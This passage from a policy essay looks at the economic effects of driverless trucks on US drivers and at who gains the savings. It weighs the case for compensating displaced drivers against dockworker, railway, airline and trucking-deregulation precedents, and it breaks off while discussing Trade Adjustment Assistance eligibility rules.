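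Owner-operators made up 35% of the drivers in that survey. The major earnings studies use employers' payroll records, so they reveal little about people who work for themselves. An owner-operator can lose a large part of their income without losing any work. Suppose one earns $200,000 in freight charges and spends $140,000 on the truck, fuel and insurance, leaving $60,000. If competition from driverless trucks lowers freight rates by 10%, revenue falls to $180,000 and the driver keeps $40,000, a third less. An owner-operator who quits may still owe money on a truck that has lost value because others are selling too, and most owner-operators can't claim unemployment insurance.

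Leasing a truck adds to a driver's risk. Viscelli found that carriers persuade many dissatisfied new drivers to lease a tractor and become contractors. After paying for the lease and running costs, these drivers often take home less than the minimum wage, so they can't absorb a fall in rates.

### Drivers who keep driving for less

A driver can also lose income by moving to a worse driving job. Viscelli argues that work at transfer hubs will probably resemble work at ports, where drivers shuttle containers over short distances. In surveys he cites, port drivers worked an average of 59 hours a week. More than 80% of them were contractors, who earned $28,783 a year, while employees earned $35,000.

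Several things could push hub work in that direction. Local trucks can be old and cheap, so new operators can easily enter the business and undercut others. Drivers paid by the load would spend more of the day waiting without pay. Apps that match loads with drivers could make drivers compete for every trip. More people would want the work because it lets them sleep at home. More than 10 million Americans hold a commercial driving licence, while only about 3 million trucks on the road require one.

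The table compares average pay in the mid-2010s, using Viscelli's figures.

| Old job | Local less-than-truckload route ($59,600) | Port work as an employee ($35,000) | Port work as a contractor ($28,783) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less-than-truckload highway driver ($69,208) | 14% less | 49% less | 58% less |
| Truckload driver, dry trailers ($46,641) | 28% more | 25% less | 38% less |

Less-than-truckload drivers have the most to lose, though the Teamsters could reduce their members' losses by negotiating transfers to local routes. Truckload drivers would gain from the same local jobs but seldom have a union to negotiate such transfers.

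There are good objections to Viscelli's argument. His figure for local pickup and delivery, $35,610, is the average for drivers of light trucks and vans. Hub drivers will need a commercial licence and will drive heavy tractors, like the local less-than-truckload drivers who earned $57,000 to $61,000 in most of his regional figures. Annual pay also doesn't account for hours. A port employee on $35,000 for 59 hours a week earns nearly $12 an hour, slightly more than a truckload driver on $50,000 for 90 hours. A truckload driver who took that port job would lose income but work about 30 fewer hours a week and sleep at home. One who became a port contractor, at under $10 an hour, would earn less both per year and per hour.

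The port comparison therefore shows the risks of contract work more than it predicts what will happen in all local driving. Viscelli expects the outcome to depend on labour law, particularly on whether companies can treat hub drivers as contractors.

Drivers who keep their jobs may also lose a little. In Pennsylvania, Jacobson and colleagues found that people who kept their jobs at shrinking firms fell behind workers elsewhere by roughly $300 a quarter. Viscelli expects small carriers to cut wages on routes where they compete with driverless trucks.

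### Where the losses would fall

The first driverless routes cross the Sun Belt, but the drivers who lose work on them may live far away. A truckload driver from Mississippi might haul a load from Dallas to Phoenix one week and from Atlanta to Chicago the next.

The first long driverless routes run through Texas, New Mexico and Arizona, which are not the states that depend most on trucking jobs. Groshen and colleagues compared heavy-truck driving's share of jobs in each state with its share nationally. The share was about 2.3 times the national figure in North Dakota, Arkansas and Nebraska, twice the national figure in Iowa, and at least 50% above it in Wyoming, Mississippi, Tennessee and South Dakota. It was only 23% above the national figure in Texas, average in New Mexico and 28% below in Arizona.

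These figures come from a survey of employers, so they don't show where drivers live. J.B. Hunt is based in Arkansas and Werner in Nebraska, which may help explain why both states rank so high. The Center for Global Policy Solutions used a census survey of households instead, though it counted all driving jobs. Mississippi ranked first, with 3.7% of workers driving for a living, compared with 2.9% nationally. Wyoming, West Virginia, Idaho and North Dakota came next.

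State averages can hide a rural county where driving is one of the few well-paid jobs open to people without a degree. If several carriers lay off drivers there, people with the same licence and experience will compete for a few vacancies. In the Pennsylvania study, workers displaced around Pittsburgh, where unemployment was high, lost $700 more a quarter than those around Philadelphia, after allowing for their former industry.

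Towns that depend on truck stops would lose drivers' spending, and how much they lose depends on where the freight runs. Suppose 200 drivers stop in a town each night and each spends $30 on food, showers and other things, for a total of about $2.2 million a year. If driverless trucks replace a fifth of those drivers, the town loses about $440,000 a year, plus fuel sales if the trucks fill up at transfer hubs instead. Cooks, cashiers and cleaners would lose hours or jobs, even if few truck drivers live in the town.

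## Who gains, and should they compensate the drivers?

Part of what drivers lose becomes a saving for someone else. Carriers spent an average of $1.03 a mile on drivers in 2025, about 82 cents in wages and 21 cents in benefits, according to Truckers News' *Trucking's operational costs reached new high of $2.336 per mile in 2025* (2026). Each mile hauled without a driver therefore saves about a dollar in driver costs. That saving could go to the technology developer, the carrier, the shipper (the business whose goods are on the truck) or the consumer who buys those goods. The split depends on how hard firms compete at each stage.

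### Where the dollar goes

Aurora wants to charge at least 85 cents a mile for its self-driving system. A carrier will pay nearly as much for the system as for a driver, or more if the truck also earns more, so a developer with few rivals can charge almost the full cost of the driver. *Aurora Innovation at Canaccord Genuity Conference*, an earlier report on the company's plans, gave a price range of 65 to 85 cents. CFi.CN reports that Aurora has since introduced hardware that it expects to cut hardware costs by more than half, but Aurora's price target has gone up.

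Until driverless trucks become cheaper per mile than human-driven ones, there is little saving to divide, and investors are paying much of the cost. Aurora lost $270 million in the second quarter of 2026 on revenue of $2 million. Goldman Sachs expects driverless trucks to become cheaper in 2028, according to Axios' *The math is improving for autonomous trucks* (2026), though the developer Bot Auto says its trucks already are between Houston and Dallas. FreightWaves' *Aurora and Hirschbach expand partnership for 500 Aurora Driver-powered trucks* reports that Aurora expects its subscription business to have high margins eventually.

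Competition between developers would change the split of the gains most. *Macroeconomic Impacts of Automated Driving Systems in Long-Haul Trucking* (Waschik, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) puts the extra cost of a driverless truck at $100,000, falling to $50,000 as the technology spreads. Over a million miles, that is 5 to 10 cents a mile. Developers can't charge that little, because they also have to pay for remote staff, software and years of research. But if several of them served the same route, they could undercut each other to win customers. It is unclear how many will survive. A new developer needs a lot of capital and its own safety case, and some apparent rivals, such as Volvo, will use Aurora's system.

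Most carriers will struggle to keep their share. Truckload carriers had operating margins below 1% in 2025, or about 2 cents a mile on costs of $2.34 (American Transportation Research Institute [ATRI], 2026). If one carrier passes on even part of the 15-cent saving, the others have to automate and cut their rates too.

This takes time, however, because while people still drive most trucks, the cost of human-driven trucks sets the going rate, and a carrier with cheaper trucks can keep the difference. Large carriers will probably benefit first, since ATRI found that fleets of more than 1,000 trucks still had healthy margins. In an older Heavy Duty Trucking article, the analyst Vernon doubted that freight rates would necessarily fall, because the savings would go mainly to firms with the money to invest.

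Carriers also gain by running each truck more. *Driverless trucks move beyond trials* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that Aurora's trucks are covering more than 225,000 miles a year, over twice the usual figure. If insurance and loan interest cost $20,000 a year per truck, they come to 20 cents a mile at 100,000 miles and about 9 cents at 225,000. The saving on the truck itself is smaller because heavier use wears it out sooner.

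Shippers face the same pressure as carriers. A supermarket that keeps its freight savings risks losing customers to one that cuts prices, while a manufacturer with few rivals can keep more. The table shows how a dollar might be divided. Only the 85-cent figure comes from Aurora. The other figures are based on the assumptions that competing carriers keep 5 cents, that shippers pass on four-fifths of what they receive, and that competition would push the developer's price down to 30 cents.

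| Where firms compete | Developer | Carrier | Shipper | Consumer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly anywhere yet | 85¢ | 15¢ | 0¢ | 0¢ |
| Among carriers | 85¢ | 5¢ | 2¢ | 8¢ |
| Among carriers and developers | 30¢ | 5¢ | 13¢ | 52¢ |

### How large are the gains?

Waschik and colleagues also estimated the benefits of driverless trucks, using the federal model that projected at most 11,000 layoffs a year. Over 30 years, the gain would average $35 a year per US resident if carriers adopt the trucks slowly and $69 if they adopt them fast, or $11.4 billion and $22.8 billion a year in total. The gain is the increase in what households can consume, excluding medical spending, plus a value for lives saved on the road.

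Average earnings rise by $203 to $267 per worker a year. This can't be added to the consumption gain, because people pay for consumption out of their earnings. Earnings rise because carriers invest in driverless trucks, which raises capital per worker, and employers then bid up wages for a workforce whose size the model takes as given. The figure is an average for all workers, including nurses and cashiers, so displaced drivers could still earn much less.

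The gains are larger in Taylor and Waschik's revised model, at about $18 billion to $36 billion a year. Both versions assume that trucking is competitive and that the technology costs only the 5 to 10 cents a mile worked out above. If Aurora can keep charging 85 cents a mile, much more of the gain will go to its shareholders and less to shoppers.

Both versions may also overstate the savings on trucks. They assume automation cuts the capital needed for long-haul trucking by 45%, a figure taken from a McKinsey estimate of the fall in the total cost of ownership. That total usually includes the driver, so the model may count part of the labour saving twice. *Macroeconomic Impacts of Automated Long-Haul Trucking* (2025), a conference presentation of the federal study, cautions that the study relies on an understanding of the industry that is five to six years old and ignores any growth in local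 driving.

The newer estimate comes from the industry. Aurora commissioned it from the consultancy Steer Group and published the main results in *Autonomous Trucking to Put $9 Billion Back in U.S. Consumers’ Pockets Annually* (2026). Steer projects that by 2035 households would have $9 billion more to spend each year, or about $26 per resident. It also projects that driverless trucks would prevent up to 23,000 crashes and 490 deaths a year, with safety benefits worth $9.4 billion.

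These figures assume a rapid rollout, with 170,000 driverless trucks covering 33 billion miles a year, according to FreightWaves' *Self-driving trucks could deliver $9 billion in annual consumer savings, report finds*. Steer also projects that the industry will account for $70 billion of GDP, but that measures the industry's size rather than the added output, since much of that freight would have moved anyway.

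Cannon (2026) reports in *Going driverless would drop trucking insurance 40%* that Steer expects the cost of running a truck to fall by 15% to 25% a mile, or 35 to 58 cents on ATRI's average cost. Replacing a driver at $1.03 a mile with a subscription at 85 cents a mile saves only 18 cents, so the rest would have to come from fuel, insurance and heavier use, or from a lower subscription price. Steer's estimate that driverless trucks would use up to 32% less fuel, saving $5.7 billion a year, looks high. The federal model uses a figure of about 5%, which would reduce that saving to roughly $0.9 billion.

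The safety estimates are even further apart. Waschik and colleagues calculated that automating the entire long-haul fleet would have prevented about 155 deaths in 2017. Their figure is deliberately low because they counted only crashes involving a single truck. Safety makes up only about 5% of the total gain they estimate. Steer estimates that driverless trucks would save three times as many lives with about 15% of the market. Crashes involving large trucks kill about 5,300 people a year, and 15% of that is roughly 800, so Steer's figure implies that driverless trucks would prevent about 60% of the deaths on the miles they take over.

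That is possible, but driverless trucks have not driven far enough to test it. Large-truck crashes kill very roughly one person for every 40 million miles driven, and Aurora had passed only 500,000 driverless miles by autumn 2026. FreightWaves cites a 90% fall in serious and fatal crashes for Waymo's robotaxis, but those drive mostly in cities.

The gains would also vary by region. Economists at the University of Illinois estimate that driverless trucks could cut transport costs by 35% (University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, *Paper: Self-driving trucks will redraw US economic map*). Exports to other states would grow fastest, in percentage terms, in states such as Mississippi, Arkansas and Iowa. All three depend heavily on trucking jobs, so a factory in Arkansas could gain from cheaper freight while drivers in the same town lose their jobs.

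### Could the winners afford to pay?

About 340 million US residents would each gain $35 to $69 a year, or $12 billion to $23 billion in total. If 11,000 drivers were laid off in the worst year and each lost $80,000 to $120,000, as Groshen and colleagues estimated for displaced workers, their losses would total $0.9 billion to $1.3 billion. Even the higher figure is less than $4 per resident.

This comparison sets one year of gains against losses spread over about 20 years of a driver's working life. The 11,000 layoffs happen only if adoption is fast, so they should be paired with the $23 billion. The gains and losses also come from different models, and the one used for the gains doesn't subtract displaced workers' lasting pay cuts.

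The loss estimates also leave out many people, including owner-operators, drivers who keep working for lower pay, and railway workers who lose work to cheaper trucks. But the gains exceed the losses by so much that even large errors would not change which is bigger. If all 559,000 long-haul drivers in the federal model lost $120,000 each, the total would be $67 billion, or about three years of the average gains under fast adoption.

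Timing is a bigger problem, because a compensation fund would have to pay many drivers before most of the benefits had arrived. Under fast adoption, layoffs start after about nine years. The gain averages 0.20% of household consumption over the 30 years but reaches 0.36% in the final year, so it is smaller early on.

A change passes the Kaldor–Hicks test if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead. On these figures, driverless trucks easily pass, though the test doesn't require the winners to pay the losers. Without a transfer, a driver who loses $80,000 gets back about $1,400 over 20 years as an average consumer. Along with the Steer results, Aurora announced a $1 million grant for training in new jobs in the industry, which is about as much as a dozen displaced workers would lose.

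### The case for compensation

The International Transport Forum argues that, in fairness, the main beneficiaries should fund the help for drivers. In its 2017 report, it proposed selling permits to operators whose costs fall, with contributions from other road users because they would be safer. The road transport industry, truck makers and transport unions helped pay for the study.

One objection to making the winners pay is that they have done nothing wrong. A carrier that replaces its drivers takes business from them just as a cheaper rival would, and people don't normally owe compensation for competing. Much of a driver's lost pay is also a transfer, since someone else now keeps the money. But some losses benefit nobody, such as months out of work, skills that no longer have a use, and damage to health. People can also owe a share of a windfall without being at fault. A harder problem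 is that competition may spread the savings across almost every household, and making them all pay would then look much like ordinary taxation.

A stronger argument for compensation is that it works as insurance. Suppose that 11,000 of 400,000 long-haul drivers lose $80,000 each in a year, and nobody can predict which ones. A fair premium would be $2,200 per driver. Most people would rather pay a modest premium than risk losing more than a year's pay, yet no insurer sells this cover. The drivers most likely to lose their jobs would be the keenest to buy it, which would raise the premium and drive the others away. Layoffs would also come in waves, which could bankrupt an insurer that covered only truckers. A government can avoid both problems by making everyone contribute, at a cost of about $2.60 per resident. But the same argument supports insuring every worker against displacement, whatever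 the cause, and gives no reason to charge Aurora in particular.

Supporters of compensation also point out that the public helped pay for the technology. Early work on self-driving vehicles grew out of races organised by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Urmson told Congress that he worked on Carnegie Mellon University's teams for those races, then helped found Google's self-driving car project and later Aurora. Carnegie Mellon won $2 million in the 2007 race. Private investors have since spent far more. Aurora alone used $225 million in operating cash in the second quarter of 2026. Public funding weakens a developer's claim to keep all the profit, but since the money came from taxpayers in general, it could justify repaying the Treasury. Drivers would need a further claim to be paid first.

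The last argument for compensating drivers is that it could reduce opposition to the trucks. People who expect to lose a lot and get nothing have a strong reason to fight the trucks through lawsuits and restrictive laws, as the Teamsters are doing in California. If a fight delayed the trucks by a year, the lost gains could be many times the cost of compensation. However, compensation may not end the opposition, because drivers may not trust a promise that a later Congress could break, and a union whose strength depends on its members' jobs may prefer to protect the jobs. Paying the groups most able to obstruct the trucks would also favour unionised drivers over truckload drivers.

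### The case against special treatment

It seems unfair to give $80,000 to a driver replaced by a driverless truck but only ordinary unemployment benefits to a driver laid off in a freight slump, who may have the same mortgage and the same experience. ATRI found that carriers cut their truck numbers by 2.4% in 2025, during a long freight slump, and left another 10% of their trucks without a driver. It seems just as unfair to leave out a truck-stop cook who loses work because fewer drivers come in.

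The best reply to this objection is that automation can shrink the whole occupation for good, whereas after a slump carriers start hiring again and a driver's experience regains its value. That is a reason to pay more to people with larger and longer-lasting losses, but a cook or railway worker could qualify on the same grounds. Supporters can also argue that Congress may agree to help truckers when it would never agree to help everyone. The objection is convincing against a scheme reserved for truckers, but much less so against better insurance for all displaced workers.

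Louis Kaplow, a legal economist at Harvard, made a broader case against relief in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986). He was writing about losses from changes in the law, which he compared to losses from market changes. He argued that people who expect the government to cover their losses have less reason to prepare for change, and that private insurance and diversification usually spread the risk better. On this view, a promise to compensate truckers would encourage a 25-year-old to take up long-haul driving, or an owner-operator to borrow for a new truck, just before the work disappeared.

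Investors can spread their risk by holding shares in many companies, but drivers can't spread theirs across many careers. Kaplow responded to the lack of private cover by arguing that insurers often stay out of a market because insured people take less care, and that a government scheme would have the same problem. That is a good reason to cover only part of the loss. If a programme paid half of an $80,000 loss, the driver would still bear $40,000 of it and have a strong incentive to plan ahead. The incentive problem is also smaller for people already in mid-career, because a payment announced now can't change the occupation they chose 15 years ago. However, it could lead workers in other threatened jobs to expect compensation too.

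Some economists would add that drivers' pay already reflects the risk of losing their jobs. Other things being equal, employers have to pay more to fill dangerous or insecure jobs, so a driver who had collected that premium for years would be paid twice if compensated. The premium would be hard to detect. A 10% chance of losing $80,000 over the next decade is an expected loss of $800 a year, or about 1.4% of median pay. ATRI reports that driver pay rose more slowly than inflation in both 2024 and 2025, but the freight slump could have hidden a premium that small.

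Workers can bargain only over risks they know about. Most drivers now in their forties chose the job long before a truck could carry freight with nobody on board. People who start today have more warning, so the argument that drivers could have bargained for extra pay applies better to them, but even they hear conflicting messages. "If someone drives a truck today, they can retire as a driver," Aurora stated when it released the Steer results. A driver who believed that would see no reason to ask for extra pay. Yet 33 billion driverless miles a year would replace the work of about 300,000 long-haul drivers. If there were 400,000 at the end of 2026, a tenth of those remaining left each year and freight didn't grow, about 55,000 would still have to lose their jobs by the end of 2035, even if carriers hired nobody in the meantime.

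## Who paid when earlier transport jobs disappeared?

Since the 1930s, four groups of American transport workers have faced changes that cut their industries' costs and made their jobs less secure. Dockworkers and railway staff won substantial payments from their employers. Congress promised cash to airline staff but never funded it, and truck drivers got nothing when deregulation cut their pay in the 1980s.

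| Case | Who made the deal | Who qualified | What they got | Who paid | Who missed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacific docks, 1960 | The dockworkers' union and port employers | Senior dockworkers and clerks | Guaranteed weekly pay, early retirement, lump sums | Employers | Junior and casual dockworkers |
| Railways, from 1936 | Rail unions and most railways | Staff who lost jobs or pay through mergers | Several years of lost pay or a lump sum, plus moving costs | The merging railways | At first, staff cut for any other reason |
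| Airlines, 1978 | Congress | Long-serving airline staff | Priority for airline jobs; the promised cash never came | Nobody, though the Treasury was meant to | Nearly everyone |
| Trucking, 1980 | Nobody | Nobody | Nothing | Nobody | All drivers |

### The Pacific docks

In the 1950s, union rules kept crews on the Pacific docks large, with eight men assigned to each hatch of a ship and only four working at a time. Crews also had to set palletised cargo down on the pier and restack it on another pallet before loading it.

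By 1957 the leaders of the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union had concluded that new methods would come whatever they did. They decided to let employers "buy out the property rights" members held in the old rules, according to Keesling's *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends* (1979). In October 1960 the two sides agreed that employers could change how crews worked and bring in labour-saving machines (Pacific Maritime Association, *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization*, 1960). In return, employers paid $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million, bringing the total to $29 million.

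The fund guaranteed a minimum weekly income and paid for early retirement, lump sums and disability benefits, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Pacific Longshore Industry, 1934-65* (1966). The deal also banned layoffs caused by automation. Time's *The Man Who Made The Most of Automation* put the guarantee at 35 hours' pay a week, or about $112. A man with 25 years on the docks could retire at 62 on a higher pension, or work until 65 and collect $7,920, about 16 months of guaranteed pay.

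The employers limited what they could owe. The guarantee applied only if hours fell because of the new methods, not because of a slump in trade. Benefits would shrink if the fund ran short. If dockworkers broke the agreement by stopping work, employers could withhold up to $13,650 a day.

Only "fully registered" men qualified, which left out casual workers and the "B men", who got work only after the fully registered men had taken their pick. Younger registered men got the pay guarantee and the ban on layoffs, so FoundSF's *B Men and Automation*, a hostile account, goes too far when it argues that the deal helped only men near retirement who had joined the industry before 1948. The B men had neither protection, even though the same machines threatened their work.

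Few registered men needed the guarantee. Trade boomed during the Vietnam War, and total hours of dock work rose from 23.8 million in 1960 to 26.7 million in 1966, according to Keesling. When the agreement ended that year, about $13 million was left in the fund. The union distributed it as $1,200 bonuses to 10,000 full-time men, according to FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*.

Employers gained much more than they paid. Keesling estimated that if productivity had stayed at its 1960 level, they would have had to pay for extra hours worth almost $4.1 billion up to 1977. The same method gives about $160 million for 1961 to 1966, more than five times the size of the fund. Employers had to buy the cranes and other equipment, so neither figure is pure profit, and some of the improvement would probably have come without the deal.

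The 1966 renewal raised the retirement payment to $13,000 but dropped the pay guarantee. Containers, which let a crane move a whole truckload at once, soon cut the work sharply, and by 1977 dockworkers worked only 12 million hours a year. In 1971 they began a strike that closed the ports for 134 days. They won a new guarantee of 36 hours' pay a week for fully registered men and 18 for B men, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Pacific Longshore Workers, August 1969-July 1975*. Employers capped their liability for the guarantee at $5.2 million a year.

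Lincoln Fairley, the union's former research director, concluded in 1979 that dockworkers had suffered only a temporary setback, as Air Freight News recounts. Fairley had helped negotiate the 1960 deal, but later events mostly support his conclusion for the people who stayed. In 2008 the union agreed to let employers automate whole terminals in exchange for better benefits. Full-time registered workers earned an average of $243,000 in 2024, according to the Pacific Maritime Association's *Contract Highlights*. The lasting loss fell on people who were never hired, as the number of workers covered by the coast's contract fell from about 18,000 in 1958 to 13,000 in 1973.

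### The East Coast settlement of 2025

On the Atlantic and Gulf coasts, a different union, the International Longshoremen's Association, fought containers much harder. It eventually won a guaranteed annual income for members who lost hours because of containers. According to Levinson, a tax on containers was still funding payments to New York dockworkers for that loss in 2005.

Automation was the hardest issue when the union's contract expired in 2024. Port operators argued that American ports were falling behind Rotterdam, Dubai and Singapore. Dockworkers struck for three days in October, and the two sides settled in January 2025, six days before a second strike was due (Husch Blackwell, 2025). Donald Trump, then president-elect, supported the union, posting that the savings from automation were "nowhere near the distress, hurt and harm it causes for American workers" (Fortune, 2025).

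The *Master Contract* of USMX, the port employers' alliance, runs until September 2030. It raises the top basic wage from $39 to $63 an hour and bans fully automated terminals and equipment, which it defines as "devoid of human interaction". It also bans remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes. Employers can still bring in partly automated equipment, such as remotely operated yard cranes, but they must have at least one operator per crane when trucks and ships are being served at the same time.

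An employer that wants new technology must first negotiate staffing with the local union. If they can't agree within 120 days, a joint committee has another 30 days to settle the dispute. If that fails, an arbitrator makes a binding decision. The union can therefore delay partly automated equipment and bargain over jobs, but it can't block the equipment forever. A terminal that breaks the rules pays $10,000 a day into a fund for local dockworkers.

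Shipping lines also pay three royalties, each $1 a ton, on containers that workers other than dockworkers pack or unpack. Two fund annual payments to dockworkers and the third pays for health care. The oldest dates from 1960, the year of the Pacific deal. The royalties grow with the amount of cargo, whereas the Pacific employers paid a fixed sum each year.

This settlement mainly protects jobs, whereas the 1960 deal bought out the rules that protected them. About 24,000 container workers at 14 ports benefit, according to FreightWaves' *ILA, port employers sign historic 6-year contract*. Future workers again get less, because new hires start at $27 or $30 an hour and take four years to reach the top rate, and ports that become more efficient may hire fewer of them.

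### The railways

Railway mergers in the 1930s threatened the jobs of clerks, mechanics and train crews, because a combined railway needed fewer offices, workshops and stations. A 1933 emergency law limited these job losses, but it was due to expire in 1936, and the unions were pressing Congress for a permanent one. Most railways settled with the unions by signing the Washington Job Protection Agreement.

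Time described the terms that year. If a merger pushed someone into a lower-paid job, the railway had to make up the difference for five years, or until the employee was promoted. If the employee had to move house, the railway paid the travel costs and either took over the lease or bought the home at full value. People who lost their jobs could choose a lump sum or a series of payments, and those with longer service received more.

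The agreement covered only changes that two or more railways made jointly, such as a merger or a shared station. A railway that bought diesel locomotives and needed fewer people to run them owed nothing. The unions spent decades closing this gap. A later agreement, reproduced by the machinists' union IAM (2006), gave mechanics and other workshop staff the same pay protection when their own railway changed its operations.

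In 1940 Congress made protection for staff a condition of federal approval for railway mergers. In 1979 the railways' regulator set more generous standard terms, known as the New York Dock conditions, which allow payments for up to six years. The Federal Railroad Administration (2022) applies similar terms to projects that receive federal money, and nobody gets protection for longer than they had worked for the railway.

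That last rule would matter a lot for truck drivers. Suppose a driver moves from a $57,000 job to one paying $45,000, a loss of $12,000 a year. The average less-than-truckload driver has been with the same carrier for 7.9 years and would collect the full six years of payments, or $72,000. The average truckload driver has been with the same carrier for 2.8 years and would collect $33,600, even after decades of driving for other carriers.

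Because the merging railways paid, they had to count the harm to their staff as a cost of the merger. A merger that saved too little to cover the payments was no longer worth doing.

### Deregulation of airlines and trucking

Until 1978, federal regulators controlled which routes airlines could fly and what they could charge. When Congress removed those controls, it wanted to "soften the blow" to longtime airline staff, as Circuit Judge Williams wrote in a 1995 ruling. Under the new law, staff who lost their jobs because of deregulation would get monthly payments from the Treasury, and other airlines had to give them preference when hiring.

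Congress never funded the payments. More than seven years after the law passed, airline staff had received no substantial benefit from either part. Workers also had to show that deregulation was the major cause of their airline's bankruptcy or cutbacks, which is difficult because fuel prices, recessions and bad management can cause them too. The pilots' union and the Teamsters were still in court over the programme in 1993. Congress repealed it in 1998, according to the Department of Labor's *Airline Employee Protection Program* (2006).

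Truck drivers did worse under the 1980 deregulation law, which set up no fund for them. Before then, regulators restricted new trucking companies and let existing ones set rates together. Carriers could pay high union wages because all their main rivals did too, and customers covered the cost. Deregulation let non-union carriers enter the market and undercut them. *Labor, Employment, and Wages* reports that the Teamsters tried to get the government to reduce the harm to some members but largely failed.

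Rose (1987), in *Labor Rent Sharing and Regulation*, estimated that union drivers' pay advantage over non-union drivers fell from 50% to less than 30%. Across the industry, union drivers lost $950 million to $1.6 billion a year. Rose found no significant effect on the pay of non-union drivers.

Many union jobs disappeared. The unionized share of drivers at regulated carriers fell from about 60% in the 1970s to about 25% by 1990 (Hirsch 1993, *Trucking Deregulation and Labor Earnings*). Hirsch (1988) concluded that the Teamsters would have had to accept much larger pay cuts to prevent this. *Compensation, unionization, and deregulation in the motor carrier industry* used company records and found that pay barely changed at surviving union carriers, while many others left the industry. Much of the damage therefore came from employers going out of business, so a comparison of drivers still at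 work would miss it.

Rose's estimate could also be too high. When Hirsch compared the same drivers' pay over time, the union advantage looked far smaller. Union carriers may have hired more skilled drivers, who would have earned more anyway.

Belzer's *Paying the Toll* argues that cheaper freight came at the expense of drivers throughout the industry, through lower wages and worse conditions. After inflation, hourly pay at trucking companies eventually fell by about 23% for union drivers and 10% for non-union drivers. But pay also fell for similar workers in other industries, and Hirsch found that non-union drivers' pay closely tracked theirs up to 1985. The evidence that deregulation cut pay is therefore much stronger for union drivers. Belzer's claim about conditions is harder to test with wage data, which don't show unpaid waiting or nights away from home.

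### Did bargaining power decide who got paid?

Compensation did not depend on the size of the loss. Employers on the Pacific docks paid about $5 million a year, or roughly $20 million in mid-1980s prices, when dockworkers had more work than before. Union truck drivers lost around 50 times that much each year and received no compensation.

Bargaining power is a better explanation, but a union needs more than size and money to have it. The Teamsters had a national contract and represented most drivers at regulated carriers, but couldn't stop Congress from deregulating or new carriers from opening. A strike would have sent more freight to non-union carriers. Pacific dockworkers had more power because they could close nearly every port on the coast, and shipping lines had no easy way around them. Railway unions could oppose a merger in Congress and before the regulator. Port and railway employers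 paid because the unions could hold up something they wanted, and the delay would have cost them more.

The B men worked for the same employers as the fully registered men and faced the same machines, but they weren't full union members, had no vote on the 1960 deal and got nothing from it. Their jobs were less secure to begin with, so need can't explain why the deal favored the registered men.

The airline unions had enough influence to get a programme into law, but they then needed Congress to fund it. Dockworkers and railway staff, by contrast, had contracts that an arbitrator could enforce.

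Four cases can't rule out other explanations. Port employers and merging railways kept much of the savings, at least at first, so it was easy to see who should pay. Deregulation spread the savings among millions of passengers and customers. Congress may also have thought it odd to compensate the Teamsters for losing wages that regulation had helped to keep high, when the purpose of the law was to make freight cheaper. That objection wouldn't apply to the dockworkers' lost hours, but it might apply to some of the work rules they gave up for money.

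### What is different for long-haul drivers today

A deal like the one on the Pacific docks is possible at UPS and the unionised less-than-truckload carriers, which could offer early retirement to older highway drivers and guaranteed local work to the rest. But these carriers can't afford to pay much if non-union competitors automate without compensating their drivers. The Pacific employers were at less risk of being undercut because they bargained as a group and all paid into one fund.

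Truckload drivers have no such group to bargain with and few work rules to give up in exchange for compensation. A carrier that wants to replace them doesn't need their agreement, and neither does Aurora, which can haul the freight itself. Drivers might have hurt carriers by quitting together during a real driver shortage, but each driverless truck weakens that threat.

Rail-style protection requires an official decision that a government can attach conditions to, and nobody has to approve a carrier's plan to replace its drivers. California does require permits for driverless trucks. The Teamsters filed a lawsuit on August 5, according to the R Street Institute's *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they're suing to stop it* (2026), and it may give the union some leverage there. Employer payments would still do little for owner-operators, because they have no employer.

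A federal programme for truck drivers could easily repeat the airline failure. Suppose a carrier loses a big customer in a freight slump, lays off 200 drivers and leases 50 driverless trucks the next spring. The drivers would struggle to prove that automation was the major cause of their layoffs. Applicants to Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal programme for workers who lose their jobs to imports, have had a similar problem. Even drivers who proved this could get nothing if Congress had to approve the money every year.

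Trucking after deregulation in 1980 is the closest match to driverless trucks. Many drivers would again lose income because a cheaper competitor had pushed down freight rates or put their employer out of business, and no company would owe them compensation. The main difference is that deregulation replaced many union jobs with worse ones, so a driver whose carrier closed could look for work with the non-union companies taking over its freight. Companies that take over freight with driverless trucks would not hire new drivers for the highway. Today's truckload drivers have also already lost most of the pay advantage that the Teamsters once won.

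## Who would qualify for help?

Most displaced truckload drivers have no union contract and no claim on their carrier, so they would have to rely on a public programme. Who benefits would depend largely on its eligibility rules. A programme limited to employees would exclude owner-operators, who are about a third of long-haul drivers, however large its payments.

### How Trade Adjustment Assistance picks workers

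Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), the federal programme for workers who lose jobs to foreign competition, is the usual model for an automation programme. It paid for workers' training and gave them income support while they trained, along with smaller benefits such as moving allowances and wage insurance for people over 50. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* (2022), this was generally more than people who lost jobs for other reasons could get.

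Workers qualified as a group. They, their union, their employer or a state agency petitioned the Department of Labor, which investigated whether foreign competition had "contributed importantly" to the job losses. Under the law, a cause could be important even if another mattered more, so this test was easier to pass than the "major cause" test that airline staff faced after 1978. Investigators looked at the employer's sales and could ask its customers whether they had switched to imports. A group could also qualify if the employer had moved the work abroad. A certificate covered people who had lost their jobs up to a year before the petition, and anyone the employer laid off in the two years after the decision.

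Trucking has close equivalents to both situations. A carrier can replace its own drivers with driverless trucks, or it can lose freight to a rival that uses them. Purchase records would settle most cases in which a carrier replaced its own drivers. When a carrier loses freight, investigators would have to ask shippers why they left, and a shipper who left for a lower rate may not know whether driverless trucks made that rate possible.

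Each member of a certified group then had to qualify individually. To get income support, a worker needed at least 26 weeks of work at the same firm in the year before the layoff. This requirement is easy to meet in a factory job but hard to meet in truckload trucking. At the large carrier in Viscelli's data, half of new hires had left within about 27 weeks. A driver with 15 years of experience who changed carriers in March and lost the new job in July would get no income support.

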